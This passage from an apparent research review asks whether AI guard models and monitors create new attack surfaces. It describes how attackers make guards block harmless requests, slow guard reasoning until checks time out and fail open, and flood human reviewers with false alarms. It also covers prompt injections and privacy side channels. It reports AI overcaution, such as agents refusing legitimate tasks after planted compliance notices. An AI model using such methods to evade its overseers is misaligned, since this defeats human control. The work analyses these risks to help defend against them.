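The results for hesitant text come from GPT-4.1, while the results for overconfident text come from Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, on a different set of questions. It is therefore unclear whether Qwen lost accuracy because of the tone or because it is easier to mislead. The survey's 22 percent drop is relative and equals 17 percentage points.

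Self-critique increased the wasted computation. Token use nearly tripled for the self-critical agent, compared with a 104 percent increase for the basic agent. But it grew by only 113 percent for the branching agent, which also assesses its own work. Accuracy fell by about the same amount for all three, so the self-critical agent's extra token use is the only good evidence against self-monitoring in these results.

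The study has other weaknesses. Zhou and Wang give no sample sizes, and they say in an appendix that they will provide implementation details "once the experiments are finalized". They write that tone may do slightly less damage than explicit instructions to reason badly, but in their results it did more damage in every comparison. They also report that the agent's self-confidence fell below zero, although they define it as a ratio that cannot be negative.

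The attack probably also changed more than the tone. One rewritten biography suggests that the records of a film director's birth date are incomplete. This is a factual claim, and it gives any agent that believes it a good reason to search again.

Other evidence suggests that tone alone has a small effect. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of seven tones, from polite to very rude, on four models. For two ChatGPT models, accuracy varied by less than 1.5 percent between tones, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, rude prompts scored 2.7 percent lower than neutral ones. However, the tests varied the user's own prompt and involved no retrieved documents. Zhou and Wang's numbers suggest that outsiders can influence how much an agent checks, but the size of the effect is still uncertain.

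### Self-monitoring under pressure

*The Compliance Trap* (Kumar, 2026) tested whether pressure makes models worse at recognizing their own limits. In 133 of the 291 tasks, the model had to answer multiple-choice questions and decline those that had no answer. In 33, it had to ask for clarification of an ambiguous request, and in 125 it had to find mistakes in a draft solution. Kumar gave each task three times to 11 models, under six conditions.

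The most hostile condition combined a threat, such as one to shut the model down, with an instruction to comply. For the multiple-choice questions, the instruction was to answer every question with a letter and not refuse. Other conditions used the threat without the instruction, the instruction with a harmless message in place of the threat, or neither. The remaining conditions controlled for details of the prompt, such as its length.

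Under the threat and instruction together, eight models' scores fell by 11.9 to 30.2 percentage points. Cohen's *h*, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions, ranged from 0.27 to 0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Scores for two Claude models and the very small Gemma 2 2B barely changed. The table gives results for five of the models. Kumar measured the results in the last column in a separate run with its own baseline.

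| Model | Normal score | Drop with threat and instruction | Drop with instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.3% | 30.2 points | 9.3 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.1% | 20.8 points | 17.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 16.2 points | 26.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 11.9 points | 15.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.7% | 1.3 points | 2.2 points |

Kumar attributes the lower scores to the instruction. The threat alone changed scores by less than 3 points, while the instruction alone lowered them significantly for the same eight models. This explanation is mostly right, but adding the threat to the instruction roughly tripled DeepSeek V4 Pro's losses and reduced Gemini's.

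DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on multiple-choice questions that had no answer fell from 100 percent to 15.7 percent, because it usually picked a letter instead of declining. It did as well as before on the questions that had answers, so the losses don't reflect a general inability to answer.

But the study doesn't show that the model stopped recognizing unanswerable questions either, because the instruction forbids the behaviour that earns the points. A student who knows that a question has no answer, but isn't allowed to leave it blank, would score no better than one who doesn't know. In Nelson and Narens's terms, Kumar measured control, not monitoring. Asking the model afterwards which questions had answers, or measuring its confidence while it complied, would help separate the two.

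The other tasks have a similar problem. One instruction tells the model not to ask for clarification, and another falsely tells it that the draft solution is correct. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Kumar calls immune, lost 20.2 points on the clarification tasks. Kumar credits Anthropic's training for the Claude models' overall resistance but acknowledges that the experiment can't explain that resistance.

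The finding still matters to developers because companies often instruct customer service systems to always give an answer. That instruction may stop the refusals that another part of the system uses to decide when to bring in a person.

### Which harms need a controller

Removing the controller would prevent some of these harms but not others.

| Harm | What the same attacker could do without a controller | Does it need a controller? |
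|---|---|---|
| An expert collects fees for other people's cases | Nothing, since nobody allocates cases | Yes |
| A user gets the strong model at the weak model's price | Nothing, since every user gets the same model | Yes |
| A case goes to an expert who gets it wrong | Try to fool the base model directly | Only if the base model is harder to fool |
| A hard question stays with the weak model | Nothing further if the weak model was the only one | Only if the alternative was the strong model |
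| An agent wastes tokens on checking | Waste fewer tokens in a basic agent | No, but self-critique can make it worse |
| An agent accepts a claim too quickly | Cause about the same loss of accuracy | No |
| A model answers an unanswerable question | Give the same instruction | No |

These verdicts can change with the attacker's position. In the tests by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, an attacker who wants to give someone else worse answers must intercept and alter that person's questions. An attacker who can do that could spoil the answers even if the system had no router, by changing the meaning of the questions. A user who wants a better deal, however, only has to alter their own questions.

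The two harms that always require a controller concern how work is assigned and who pays for it. Both can occur even when every answer is correct, so a company that checks only the answers would miss them. Shafran and colleagues suggest looking instead for users whose questions are sent to the strong model unusually often.

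## Using the monitor to deny service

Blocking requests can itself be a harm, contrary to the assumption behind the veto argument, and for some attackers it is the whole aim. Such an attacker can try to make the monitor reject harmless requests, slow it down until it delays every request, or trigger more alarms than its human reviewers can handle.

### Getting harmless requests blocked

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied a service in which a guard model screens each request before the main model answers. The user's app wraps each request in a template. By exploiting a flaw in the app or tricking the user into installing a doctored template, an attacker can add a short piece of text to everything the user sends. Adding about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3, an open guard model from Meta, block more than 97 percent of harmless requests, including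 general questions, programming tasks and mathematics problems.

This attacker has both the guard's weights and the power to change another person's requests, which is a lot of access. The weights were less important, since an attacker who could only query Llama Guard 3 still blocked 85 to 87 percent of requests when the text always went at the beginning or the end, and 51 percent when its position varied. Newer versions of the guard did worse than older ones. With full access to the weights and the text in varying positions, the attack blocked 54 percent of requests on the original Llama Guard and 84 percent on the third version. Zhang and colleagues also tried two defences from jailbreak research. These made the attack less effective, but the guard then caught fewer than 30 percent of harmful requests and flagged more than 10 percent of harmless ones.

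An attacker who can rewrite someone's requests can deny them service even without a guard, by replacing every question with gibberish. Zhang and colleagues think the user is less likely to notice the added text than a more disruptive attack. Their method also works on some models without a guard. It made Vicuna, an older open chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests, reject up to 99.9 percent of harmless ones. But when the attacker could only send queries, GPT-4o rejected at most 15.5 percent, compared with up to 86.6 percent for Llama Guard 3. Putting Llama Guard 3 in front of GPT-4o would have made this attack more than five times as likely to succeed.

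A more recent attack, on guards that check images, requires no control over anyone's requests. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who posts slightly altered photos of everyday scenes online and waits for people to use them. When someone uploads one to an image editor, for example, the guard rejects the request. The researchers tested four open guard models, changing each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness steps. The guards rejected between 76 and 86 percent of the altered photos, even though the attacker didn't know what users would ask about them.

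The attacker could also choose which type of violation the monitor reported. Llama Guard 3 Vision labelled about 81 percent of one set of harmless photos as violent crime after their pixels were altered. Such false labels could be serious for users of a service that suspends accounts. In a test with smaller pixel changes, compressing the images before the check lowered the attack's success rate only from 78 to 71 percent.

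This attack requires the guard's weights. Photos made for one guard fooled the others less than 4 percent of the time, because each guard processes images differently. A company that keeps its guard's weights secret is therefore much safer from the attack. Shi and colleagues didn't check whether their photos also make unguarded models refuse, but the poor transfer between guards suggests most base models would answer normally. If so, the guard introduces a new vulnerability. A guard may be an exception if it shares its image processing with the base model, as might happen when a developer makes one from the other.

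A guard can also deny service when it correctly detects an attack. *FocusAgent* (2025) discusses web agents that stop whenever a guard detects planted instructions. The guard detected attacks well, but the agents performed very poorly because every attacked task ended at detection. Someone who wants to stop the T-shirt assistant from buying at a rival's shop could therefore post a review containing an obvious injection. A base model that had learned to ignore such instructions would have bought the shirt. *FocusAgent* proposes removing the planted text and letting the agent continue.

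Detectors that screen everything an agent reads have the same problem with false alarms. According to *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), an evaluation of such detectors, a system that gets an alarm either discards the flagged material or stops and asks a person. The paper counts the task as blocked in both cases, so a single false positive among many harmless pages is enough to block the task.

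### Refusals without a guard

Defenders of monitoring can reply that base models already refuse harmless requests, and that attackers can make them do so more often. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that models refused 12.2 percent of requests in 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber defence competition, where every request was legitimate and nobody was trying to cause refusals. Models refused 30.5 percent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of similar requests without them.

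Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, caused refusals on purpose. They attacked systems that answer questions by first looking up documents in sources that outsiders can add to. For each question, the attacker added one document that made the subject seem too risky to discuss. GPT-5.2 then refused between 68.5 and 94.5 percent of the questions it could otherwise answer, depending on the question set. Across all nine models, the figure was at least 46 percent. The attacker had no access to the target system and didn't know which model it used. The models' own safety training was enough to cause the refusals, without a separate guard.

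These results make it hard to blame forced refusals on monitors. The attack on GPT-5.2 needs less access than the one on Llama Guard 3 and works almost as well on some questions. But it required Li and colleagues to write a separate document for each question, whereas a single piece of text could make Llama Guard 3 block nearly everything a user sent.

Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, provides the best measurement of the effect of extra caution. Three models worked as agents on 51 tasks, such as analysing or publishing documents. Xiao planted a false notice of an urgent compliance hold in material that the agents would read, and ran this attack with the agents' ordinary instructions and again with an added instruction to put caution first. The table shows how often an agent completed the normal version of a task but failed when the false notice was present.

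| Model | Ordinary instructions | Caution first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

The left column shows an inherited weakness, and most of the increase in the right column is new exposure. The caution instruction is a much simpler safeguard than a guard model, but both are meant to make the system assess risks and stop when it finds one. Gemini completed 96 percent of the normal tasks under both sets of instructions, so a company that tested only normal tasks would think the extra caution did no harm. GPT-5.4's completion of normal tasks fell from 88 to 71 percent, so the instruction made it overcautious even without an attack. Xiao ran each task once and used GPT-5.4 to judge the answers, including its own.

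A model whose caution depends on the tone of a warning can also miss real risks. In seven document tasks with a genuine legal hold, DeepSeek V4 Pro always stopped when the text was phrased as a warning and never stopped when the text stated the same facts neutrally. This difference disappeared in a set of publishing tasks, so it may depend on the type of task.

Xiao undid much of the damage by telling the agents to check any warning against official records before stopping, and by labelling each piece of material with the trustworthiness of its source. On 15 document tasks with false notices, the completion rate rose from 13 to 100 percent for Gemini, from 27 to 100 percent for DeepSeek and from 33 to 73 percent for GPT-5.4. On the publishing tasks, GPT-5.4 improved only from 31 to 38 percent. Xiao supplied the labels, but a real system would have to work them out.

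### Keeping the guard busy

Many guard models write out an analysis before giving a verdict, and the agent can't act until they finish. *From Shield to Target* tests whether an attacker who can't see the guard's weights or instructions can prolong that analysis with text on a web page or in a file. The researchers used one small open guard to find such text, then tried it on seven other models acting as guards, including models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The guards wrote 13 to 63 times as much analysis as they did for harmless material of the same length.

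The paper also reports tests of six earlier methods for slowing language models, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the guard. The best of them made the analysis only 1.2 times as long, while the new text made it 27.7 times as long. The earlier methods are generally meant to distract a model with unrelated work, such as a difficult puzzle, or to make it ramble. A guard mostly ignores them because it treats a puzzle on a web page as one more thing to inspect. The new text resembles the safety analysis the guard is supposed to do, so a guard that follows its instructions faithfully produces a longer analysis.

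This is good evidence against the inheritance argument. If guards could be slowed only because they are language models, the older methods should have worked on them too. The weakness comes from the job the developer gave the model. But the comparison with older methods covers only one guard. The researchers also didn't try the new text on an unguarded agent, so they didn't establish how much of the delay an attacker could have caused without the guard. The older methods were designed for ordinary models, and an attacker could use them to slow an unguarded agent.

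In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers attacked OpenHands, an open-source programming agent that uses the same model to choose each action and rate its risk. They ran the agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 and planted text in the files of a software project. The model normally used about 84 reasoning tokens per action. Text in the project's README file, which agents tend to read early, multiplied this by 25.9 on average. By the paper's estimate, which assumes that time rises in proportion to tokens, the checks in a typical task would then take 59 minutes instead of 138 seconds. The text also made the model rate harmless actions as risky. The poisoned file stays in the project, so it can slow the agents of every developer who later works on that project.

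This case is weaker evidence than the tests of separate guards on whether monitoring adds a new attack surface. The same model acts and rates risk, so its extra reasoning might concern either or both, and the experiment has no version in which the model acts without rating risk. The researchers also needed different text from before, because this model prioritizes finishing its task. The sample may also be small. The paper describes tests on 20 programming tasks, but its summary of how many slowed down covers only three tasks for each place where the text appeared.

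The longest delays occurred in multi-agent systems where a guard checks the messages between agents. In the worst case, one check took 148 times as long as normal, or just over 12 minutes. On average, checks took about 8 times as long as normal for text in messages between agents and about 10 times as long for text in the output of their tools.

These systems also provide the clearest sign that a monitor can add a new attack surface. In one arrangement, four agents shared a guard that checked them one at a time. When one agent read the planted text, the others waited between 113 and 146 seconds, although they had read nothing unusual, and the system completed 23.3 percent less work. Without the guard, those agents would not have been in that queue. A guard that can check several agents at once would delay them less.

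Some monitors are much harder to slow. The paper tested ShieldAgent, a guard for agents that control a whole desktop computer, which its developers trained to give a short explanation and a verdict. The planted text alone did not keep it writing. It produced 18 times as many tokens only when the researchers also forced it to continue past its normal stopping point, which someone who only writes a web page can't do. A probe should be safer still, because it calculates a score and writes no analysis.

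### When no verdict arrives

A developer who sets a time limit on the guard must choose between failing open and failing closed. *From Shield to Target* compares the two using an agent that carried out ten tasks on a purpose-built shopping site, such as searching for products and checking out. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, and a guard called WebGuard checked every action. Hidden text in the attacked pages slowed the guard, which had a time limit of 30 seconds.

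| Condition | Tasks completed | Average delay per step | Checks that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.3 seconds | 0 |
| Attack, no time limit | 4 of 10 | 35.3 seconds | 5 |
| Attack, late verdict allows the action | 6 of 10 | 22.3 seconds | 17 |
| Attack, late verdict blocks the action | 3 of 10 | 57.5 seconds | 34 |

When the system failed open, the attacker effectively disabled the guard. On the checkout task, the agent entered payment details and placed an order in 11 steps, and 10 of the checks on it timed out. Failing closed created the only new exposure of the two, an outage in which the system blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions because the guard hadn't responded.

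Ten tasks are too few to measure how much either policy reduces task completion. Five completed tasks and six differ by a single purchase. Even the gap between three and six could easily be luck. If every task had a 45 percent chance of success under both policies, two sets of ten would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The agent also failed half the tasks without any attack, so many of its failures weren't caused by slow checks. And the paper doesn't explain how delays could average 57.5 seconds per step with a 30-second limit. The timeout counts are more informative, because they show directly that the planted text often kept the guard from answering in time.

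The experiment also leaves out a third option, which is to ask a person when the guard doesn't answer. That works only if people have time to review the extra cases.

### More alarms than people can check

Human reviewers can have too many alarms even when nobody attacks the monitor. Suppose that a share *p* of actions is malicious, and that the monitor catches a share *t* of these and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones. Then

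share of alarms that are real = *p* × *t* ÷ [*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) gives realistic figures from one test in which GPT-4o-mini judged whether an agent's actions fitted the user's task. The model caught 93 percent of malicious actions and wrongly flagged 3.2 percent of harmless ones. The table applies these rates to 100,000 actions.

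| Malicious actions | Real alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 46,500 | 1,600 | 96.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 930 | 3,168 | 22.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 93 | 3,197 | 2.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 3,200 | 0.3% |

About half the actions in Ge's test were malicious, so the monitor's alarms looked very reliable there. In ordinary use, attacks are probably much rarer. If one action in 1,000 is malicious, a reviewer would have to look at about 35 alarms to find each real one. (Ge also gives the 22.7 percent figure, but attributes it to the best model that ran locally. It matches GPT-4o-mini, which ran in the cloud.)

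Catching more attacks would hardly help, because at that rate only 3 percent of alarms would be real even if the monitor caught every attack. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from 3.2 percent to about 0.09 percent. Such a rate is possible, since Anthropic's final version with a probe refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, but that system detects a different kind of harm.

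The harm a false alarm does depends on who or what handles it. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes first filters that take little compute and block nothing themselves, so a false alarm only triggers a second automatic check. Human reviewers are scarcer, and *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) argues that overloaded operators tend either to ignore the alarms or to approve whatever the system recommends. It considers their distrust rational after many false alarms, but disastrous when an alarm is real. The problem is older than AI agents. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 publications and other records on screening security alerts, going back to 2015.

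An attacker can make the overload worse by surrounding one malicious action with many harmless ones that the monitor is likely to flag. Turan (2026) simulated this for a programming agent in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in its first 25 reviews. After that, its chance of catching a malicious action falls by 2 percentage points per review until it reaches 20 percent.

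If the monitor sends 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer and the attacker adds 50 harmless ones, the reviewer sees 44 harmless actions before the malicious one. The malicious action is then the 45th review, 20 past the limit. The reviewer's chance of catching it has fallen by 40 points, so the attack succeeds 40 percent of the time. With a monitor that sends only 26 percent of routine actions, the reviewer doesn't reach the limit until the attacker has added about 100. Once the attacker has added about 250, the attack succeeds 80 percent of the time with either monitor.

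In the same simulation, sending more actions for review could make the system less safe. When the monitor sent all 125 test actions to the reviewer, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only 64 percent of the actions, 42 percent of the dangerous ones got through, including those that nobody reviewed. Both figures are high partly because Turan chose difficult cases.

The simulation involved no real reviewers, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue. If people tire more slowly, or recover after a break, the attacker would need many more harmless actions. The simulation is useful for explaining how flooding could work, but not for predicting how often it would.

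An agent with no monitor would have carried out any malicious action that gets past a tired reviewer, so these misses are not a new exposure. Even in the worst case in this simulation, the reviewer stops one attack in five. The new harm is to everyone whose harmless work is waiting for approval, and to the company that pays for the reviews. Claude Code's auto mode could create a similar queue for a single user, since repeated blocks return the session to manual approval. An attacker who could trigger those blocks would leave the agent waiting for its user and bring back the approval fatigue that Anthropic introduced auto mode to relieve.

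## Private information that leaks through the monitor

The last of the five assumptions behind the veto argument is that a monitor's verdict reveals nothing useful to an attacker. Many verdicts reveal something about the monitor itself. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, for example, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) approximated the guardrail rules of three commercial chatbots by querying them, achieving a match rate above 0.92 while spending less than $85 on fees. A verdict can also reveal something about other people, which is a greater privacy concern.

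*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) compares what an attacker learns from a whole system, including its filters, with what a similarly capable attacker learns from the model alone. It calls the leak a privacy side channel if probing the other components reveals significantly more about the training data or users' queries. This comparison is close to the test of newness, applied to confidentiality.

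### When one person's result depends on another's data

After training, a base model *f* gives the answer *f*(*x*) to a query *x*, whatever anyone else has asked. A filter that consults a store of data *D* makes the result depend on that data too, so the system returns *G*(*x*, *D*). An attacker can then look for a query *x* where

*G*(*x*, *D* with the target's record) ≠ *G*(*x*, *D* without it)

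The system's response to that query shows whether the record is in the store. Researchers call this membership inference. It can be harmful even if the attacker already has the record. If the store contains data from a depression clinic, for example, membership reveals that someone was a patient there.

Base models also leak some information about which examples were in their training data, because they tend to be more confident on those examples. The relevant measure is therefore how much a filter adds to this leakage.

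### A filter that blocks memorised text

Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word. To prevent this, some developers add a filter that compares the model's output with the training data and blocks any match. The filter is a monitor because it checks the model's output and can change what the system releases.

If the filter works perfectly, any passage the system writes was not in the training data. It is harder to infer that a passage the system doesn't write was in the training data, because the model may just have been unlikely to write it. But an attacker can choose a prompt that makes the passage the obvious continuation. If the system still doesn't write it, the filter almost certainly blocked it.

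Debenedetti and colleagues tried this on GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant with a filter of this kind. They took code added to a popular open-source project on different dates and checked which pieces the filter seemed to block. Copilot could write all the code added after October 2021, which suggests that its training data ended that month. This was a harmless discovery about public code, but the researchers made it on a commercial product without knowing exactly how its filter worked.

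They then simulated a more serious leak, using three open language models from the GPT-Neo family. Their filter blocked every 20-token sequence in the models' training data. They also added 1,000 private keys, the secret codes that let a computer log in to a server, to the filter's list. Starting from the standard header of a key file, the attack recovered about 90 percent of the keys, using about 340,000 queries per key. The filter's responses confirmed each key one token at a time, so the attacker didn't have to guess a whole key at once.

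The keys existed only in the filter. The models had never trained on them, so an attacker who queried a model without the filter would have learned nothing about them. The filter was meant to protect privacy, but it created a new exposure. Because the keys were in the filter, the success rate was almost the same for a model with 125 million parameters (90.3 percent) as for one with 2.7 billion (89.8 percent).

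The number of queries is a practical obstacle. At one query per second, recovering a key would take about four days, and query limits could make it take much longer.

### A detector that remembers everyone's queries

Some attacks on image classifiers involve sending many slightly different versions of the same image. One type of detector stores a fingerprint of every query and rejects new queries that closely resemble earlier ones. At least one such detector pools the queries of all users, because an attacker could evade separate per-user records by using many accounts.

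Pooling lets anyone check whether another user has sent a particular image. They submit the image themselves and see whether the detector rejects it. Debenedetti and colleagues tested this with 2,000 images, half of which had already gone through the system, and correctly determined whether each one had.

The attack would be impossible without the detector, because the base model's answer to one user doesn't depend on what other users have sent. The attacker needs a copy of the image, or something very similar. Someone with a copy of a patient's scan could find out whether a clinic had submitted it to a diagnostic service, but couldn't use the detector to browse other patients' scans.

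Keeping separate records would stop the leak but make the detector easy to evade. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the detector could instead wait for a random number of similar queries before rejecting one, but they didn't test this. They also describe a similar leak in systems that recognise AI-written text by storing everything a model writes. Anyone can use such a system to check whether the model gave a particular answer to someone else.

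### A check on who contributes to a model

In federated learning, colluding saboteurs often send updates that are more alike than those of honest clients, whose data usually varies more. A defence called FoolsGold therefore reduces the influence of clients whose updates are too similar.

An attacker can exploit this to learn whether a target is taking part, by joining as a client with data similar to the target's. The server reduces the influence of both clients if the target is taking part, so the shared model's performance on the attacker's data improves only if the target is absent.

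Debenedetti and colleagues tested the attack with five clients training a model to recognise photos of five people. The attacker correctly guessed whether the target was taking part 85 percent of the time. Without the side channel, an attacker with unusually good information was right 67.5 percent of the time, so the side channel accounts for only part of the exposure. The size of the added leak is uncertain because the experiment was small. The two percentages would fit 34 and 27 correct guesses out of 40, a difference of only seven.

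Chuprov and colleagues present this kind of check as a security gain from metacognition. They describe servers that measure how far each update is from the consensus. This may leak less than comparing clients with one another, because a single client usually has little effect on the consensus. But they also suggest that the server could change its threshold for excluding clients when it detects a coordinated attack, which would give each client another way to affect how the server treats the others.

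Checking updates can also expose clients' private data to the server. *Meta Federated Learning* (2021) points out that a client's update can be enough to reconstruct part of its training data. Some systems prevent this with secure aggregation, which shows the server only the combined updates. A server that has to inspect each client's update can't use this protection.

### When a leaky component is worth keeping

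Debenedetti and colleagues don't conclude that developers should remove every component that leaks. They discuss the tradeoff most fully for deduplication, which removes repeated items from a dataset before training. Deduplication isn't a monitor, because there is no model to assess yet, but it creates the same kind of dependence between people's data.

An attacker can plant an altered copy of a target image in the dataset. Deduplication may remove the copy if the target is there too, so the attacker can later check for the target by testing whether the model trained on the copy. The table shows the share of targets in the training data that attackers identified at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. The first row gives the best result for an earlier attack that also planted copies.

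| Treatment of duplicates | Targets identified |
|---|---|
| None removed | 6.3% |
| All copies removed | 98.0% |
| One of several identical copies kept | 40.9% |
| One of several near-identical copies kept | 90.4% |

Deduplication can also undermine a mathematical privacy guarantee. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that including one person's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about *e*^*ε*. With *ε* = 1, that factor is 2.7. When the researchers combined this training with deduplication, they measured an *ε* of at least 7.5 for the whole system, a factor of about 1,800. The guarantee was correct for the training step, but it assumed that adding one person's image changed the dataset by one image. Here, one image determined whether 256 planted images stayed in the dataset.

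Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication, because models are much more likely to memorise repeated data, a risk they consider "far too egregious" to accept. The attack on deduplication requires someone to plant data aimed at a particular record, whereas anyone who queries a model might receive memorised text.

A developer could similarly defend the filter for memorised text. It keeps ordinary users from receiving private passages, although it helps a determined attacker confirm their contents. That tradeoff may be good for public web pages, but it is bad if the training data contains passwords or keys.

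### The conversations that train a guard

A guard model can leak private information even if it never looks anything up, because it may memorise its training data. To train a guard to recognise users in crisis, developers need examples of people in crisis, and the most realistic ones come from real conversations.

Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, tested whether an attacker with a copy of a conversation could tell whether a guard had been trained on it. They trained the guards from four open language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using public datasets in place of a company's private ones. The attack compared each guard's confidence with that of a similar classifier trained on other data.

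The attack worked best on ambiguous conversations. Any good classifier will be confident about an obvious threat, so high confidence reveals little about whether the threat was in its training data. If a guard is confident about a conversation that other classifiers are unsure about, it may have memorized the label during training.

Hughes and colleagues concentrated on such cases and identified 19 percent of the training conversations that a guard had flagged as showing distress, with a false positive rate of 5 percent. This was 3.5 times as many as the best existing method found, so that method must have found about 5.4 percent, barely more than the 5 percent expected from random guessing.

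These rates would give an attacker weak evidence about any one person. If 100 of 10,000 candidate conversations were in the training data, the attack would correctly identify 19 of them and wrongly identify 495 others. The 19 percent rate applies only to training conversations chosen for their ambiguity. The attacker also needs to see the guard's probabilities, but many services reveal only whether a guard blocked the request.

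Base models have this weakness too, since they also memorise training data. But if the company trained only the guard on these conversations, the guard creates a new exposure, because an attacker couldn't learn about them from the base model. If the company trained both models on them, the guard would add less exposure.

Developers can reduce the leak by adding noise to the guard's scores. Hughes and colleagues found that a little noise lowered the attack's AUROC (0.5 is random guessing) by 0.02 to 0.05, with a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. More noise lowered the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.70 for the smallest model.

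Repeating scarce examples in the training data made the attack much stronger, with an AUROC as high as 0.955. Paraphrasing them instead weakened the attack and still made the guard more accurate than training on each example once. Removing vulnerable conversations in advance is less promising, because the researchers found nothing in the text that reliably distinguished them.

### What response times give away

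A monitor that decides how much computation a model uses can leak information through the model's response time. A multi-exit network, for example, can stop and answer at several points. A simple controller stops it at the first point where its confidence exceeds a threshold, so hard inputs take longer than easy ones.

*Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows that response times can reveal where a network stopped with almost perfect accuracy. In one test, knowing the stopping point raised the success rate of membership inference from 68.0 to 76.8 percent.

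But multi-exit networks often leaked less than ordinary ones to begin with. In another test, a standard attack was right 71.2 percent of the time on an ordinary network and 54.1 percent on the multi-exit version, which had memorised less of its training data. The two tests used different networks and datasets, so they don't show whether the timing leak cancels out this advantage. The researchers found that delaying the answers stopped their improved attack.

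A dishonest supplier can make response times reveal much more. *Weaponizing the Exit* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a cloud company that provides a multi-exit network but can't see customers' images or the network's answers, because the network runs in protected hardware. Before deployment, the company alters the network so that images sharing a chosen trait, such as the ethnicity of the person shown, tend to stop at a particular exit. The company can then infer the trait from the response time.

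Averaged over ten traits, the attack found 71 percent of the images that had the trait, and 79 percent of the images it picked out were correct. The network's accuracy on its official task fell by less than 1.3 percent, so a customer would be unlikely to notice. The attack needs both the company's control over the model and the confidence rule. If every image went through the whole network, the response times would reveal little. Tian and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that an observer can infer a network's answer from its response time even if nobody has tampered with the network.

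Timing leaks don't require a monitor, however. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or identified the topics of users' prompts to 28 language models from the size and timing of encrypted packets. *Mirage* (2026) discusses leaks from caches that let a service reuse work when two users' prompts begin the same way. Like the pooled detector, these caches make one user's result depend on what another has sent, but their purpose is speed. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) notes more generally that if an optimisation's running time depends on the input, attackers may be able to both slow the system and learn from its timing.

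The verdict can be private too, because a refusal suggests that the person asked about something the service forbids. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a program that runs on the same machine as a language model but sends it nothing. By measuring delays in the shared memory system, the program could estimate the length of the model's replies and infer whether the model had refused someone's query.

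The method's reliability varied between runs, and an attacker could also use it on a base model that refuses requests on its own, without a guard. A guard adds to the exposure when it causes refusals the base model would not have made, including false positives that make an innocent user look suspicious.

### Records of what a monitor flagged

Companies often keep records of what their monitors flag so that people can review the decisions. These records can expose private information, as a case involving Gaggle shows. American schools use this program to scan what students write on school accounts and devices. When its algorithm detects a possible danger, such as self-harm or violence, it sends a screenshot to human reviewers, who can alert the school. Gaggle monitors students rather than an AI model, but an AI company that stores flagged conversations has a similar problem.

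*'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) reports that when journalists asked Vancouver Public Schools in Washington state for records about the software, the district accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 student documents with names included. Officials had sent links to the screenshots without realising that anyone with a link could open them. The students had written about subjects including depression, suicide and eating disorders. The screenshots may also have revealed to school officials that at least six students were gay, transgender or struggling with gender dysphoria.

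Stored conversations can leak without a monitor, often in much larger numbers. 404 Media reports that one chat app exposed 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Malwarebytes (2025) describes an unprotected server with 116 gigabytes of user logs from three AI apps. OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) describes a web portal where anyone with a Gmail account could read children's conversations. If a service already keeps every conversation, a monitor's log adds less private information that could leak.

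But a monitor's log can still make a leak worse, because it picks out the most sensitive material. A thief who steals the log doesn't have to search through 300 million messages for the damaging ones. The log also records suspicions that may be false. In Vancouver, Gaggle flagged over 1,000 documents for suicide and almost 800 for violence, but many of these were false alarms. One student had to go to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene.

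After the leak, Gaggle began requiring a login to see screenshots more than 72 hours old. Newer ones remain unprotected because, the company says, emergency contacts often receive alerts on their phones late at night and need to respond quickly.

The Vancouver district apologised but kept the software, which its staff say helps them reach students in trouble. The school board in Durham, North Carolina, had stopped using Gaggle in 2023, partly because an alert had reportedly led to a student being outed to their family. It is hard to say which district made the better choice, because Bryan and Lurye report that no independent research shows that this kind of monitoring measurably lowers suicide rates or violence.

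## Whether the monitor and the model fail together

A monitor that leaks information or blocks harmless work may still be worth having if it stops enough attacks. How much protection it adds depends on whether it fails on the same attacks as the base model, and on whether people take more risks because they have it.

### The arithmetic of a second check

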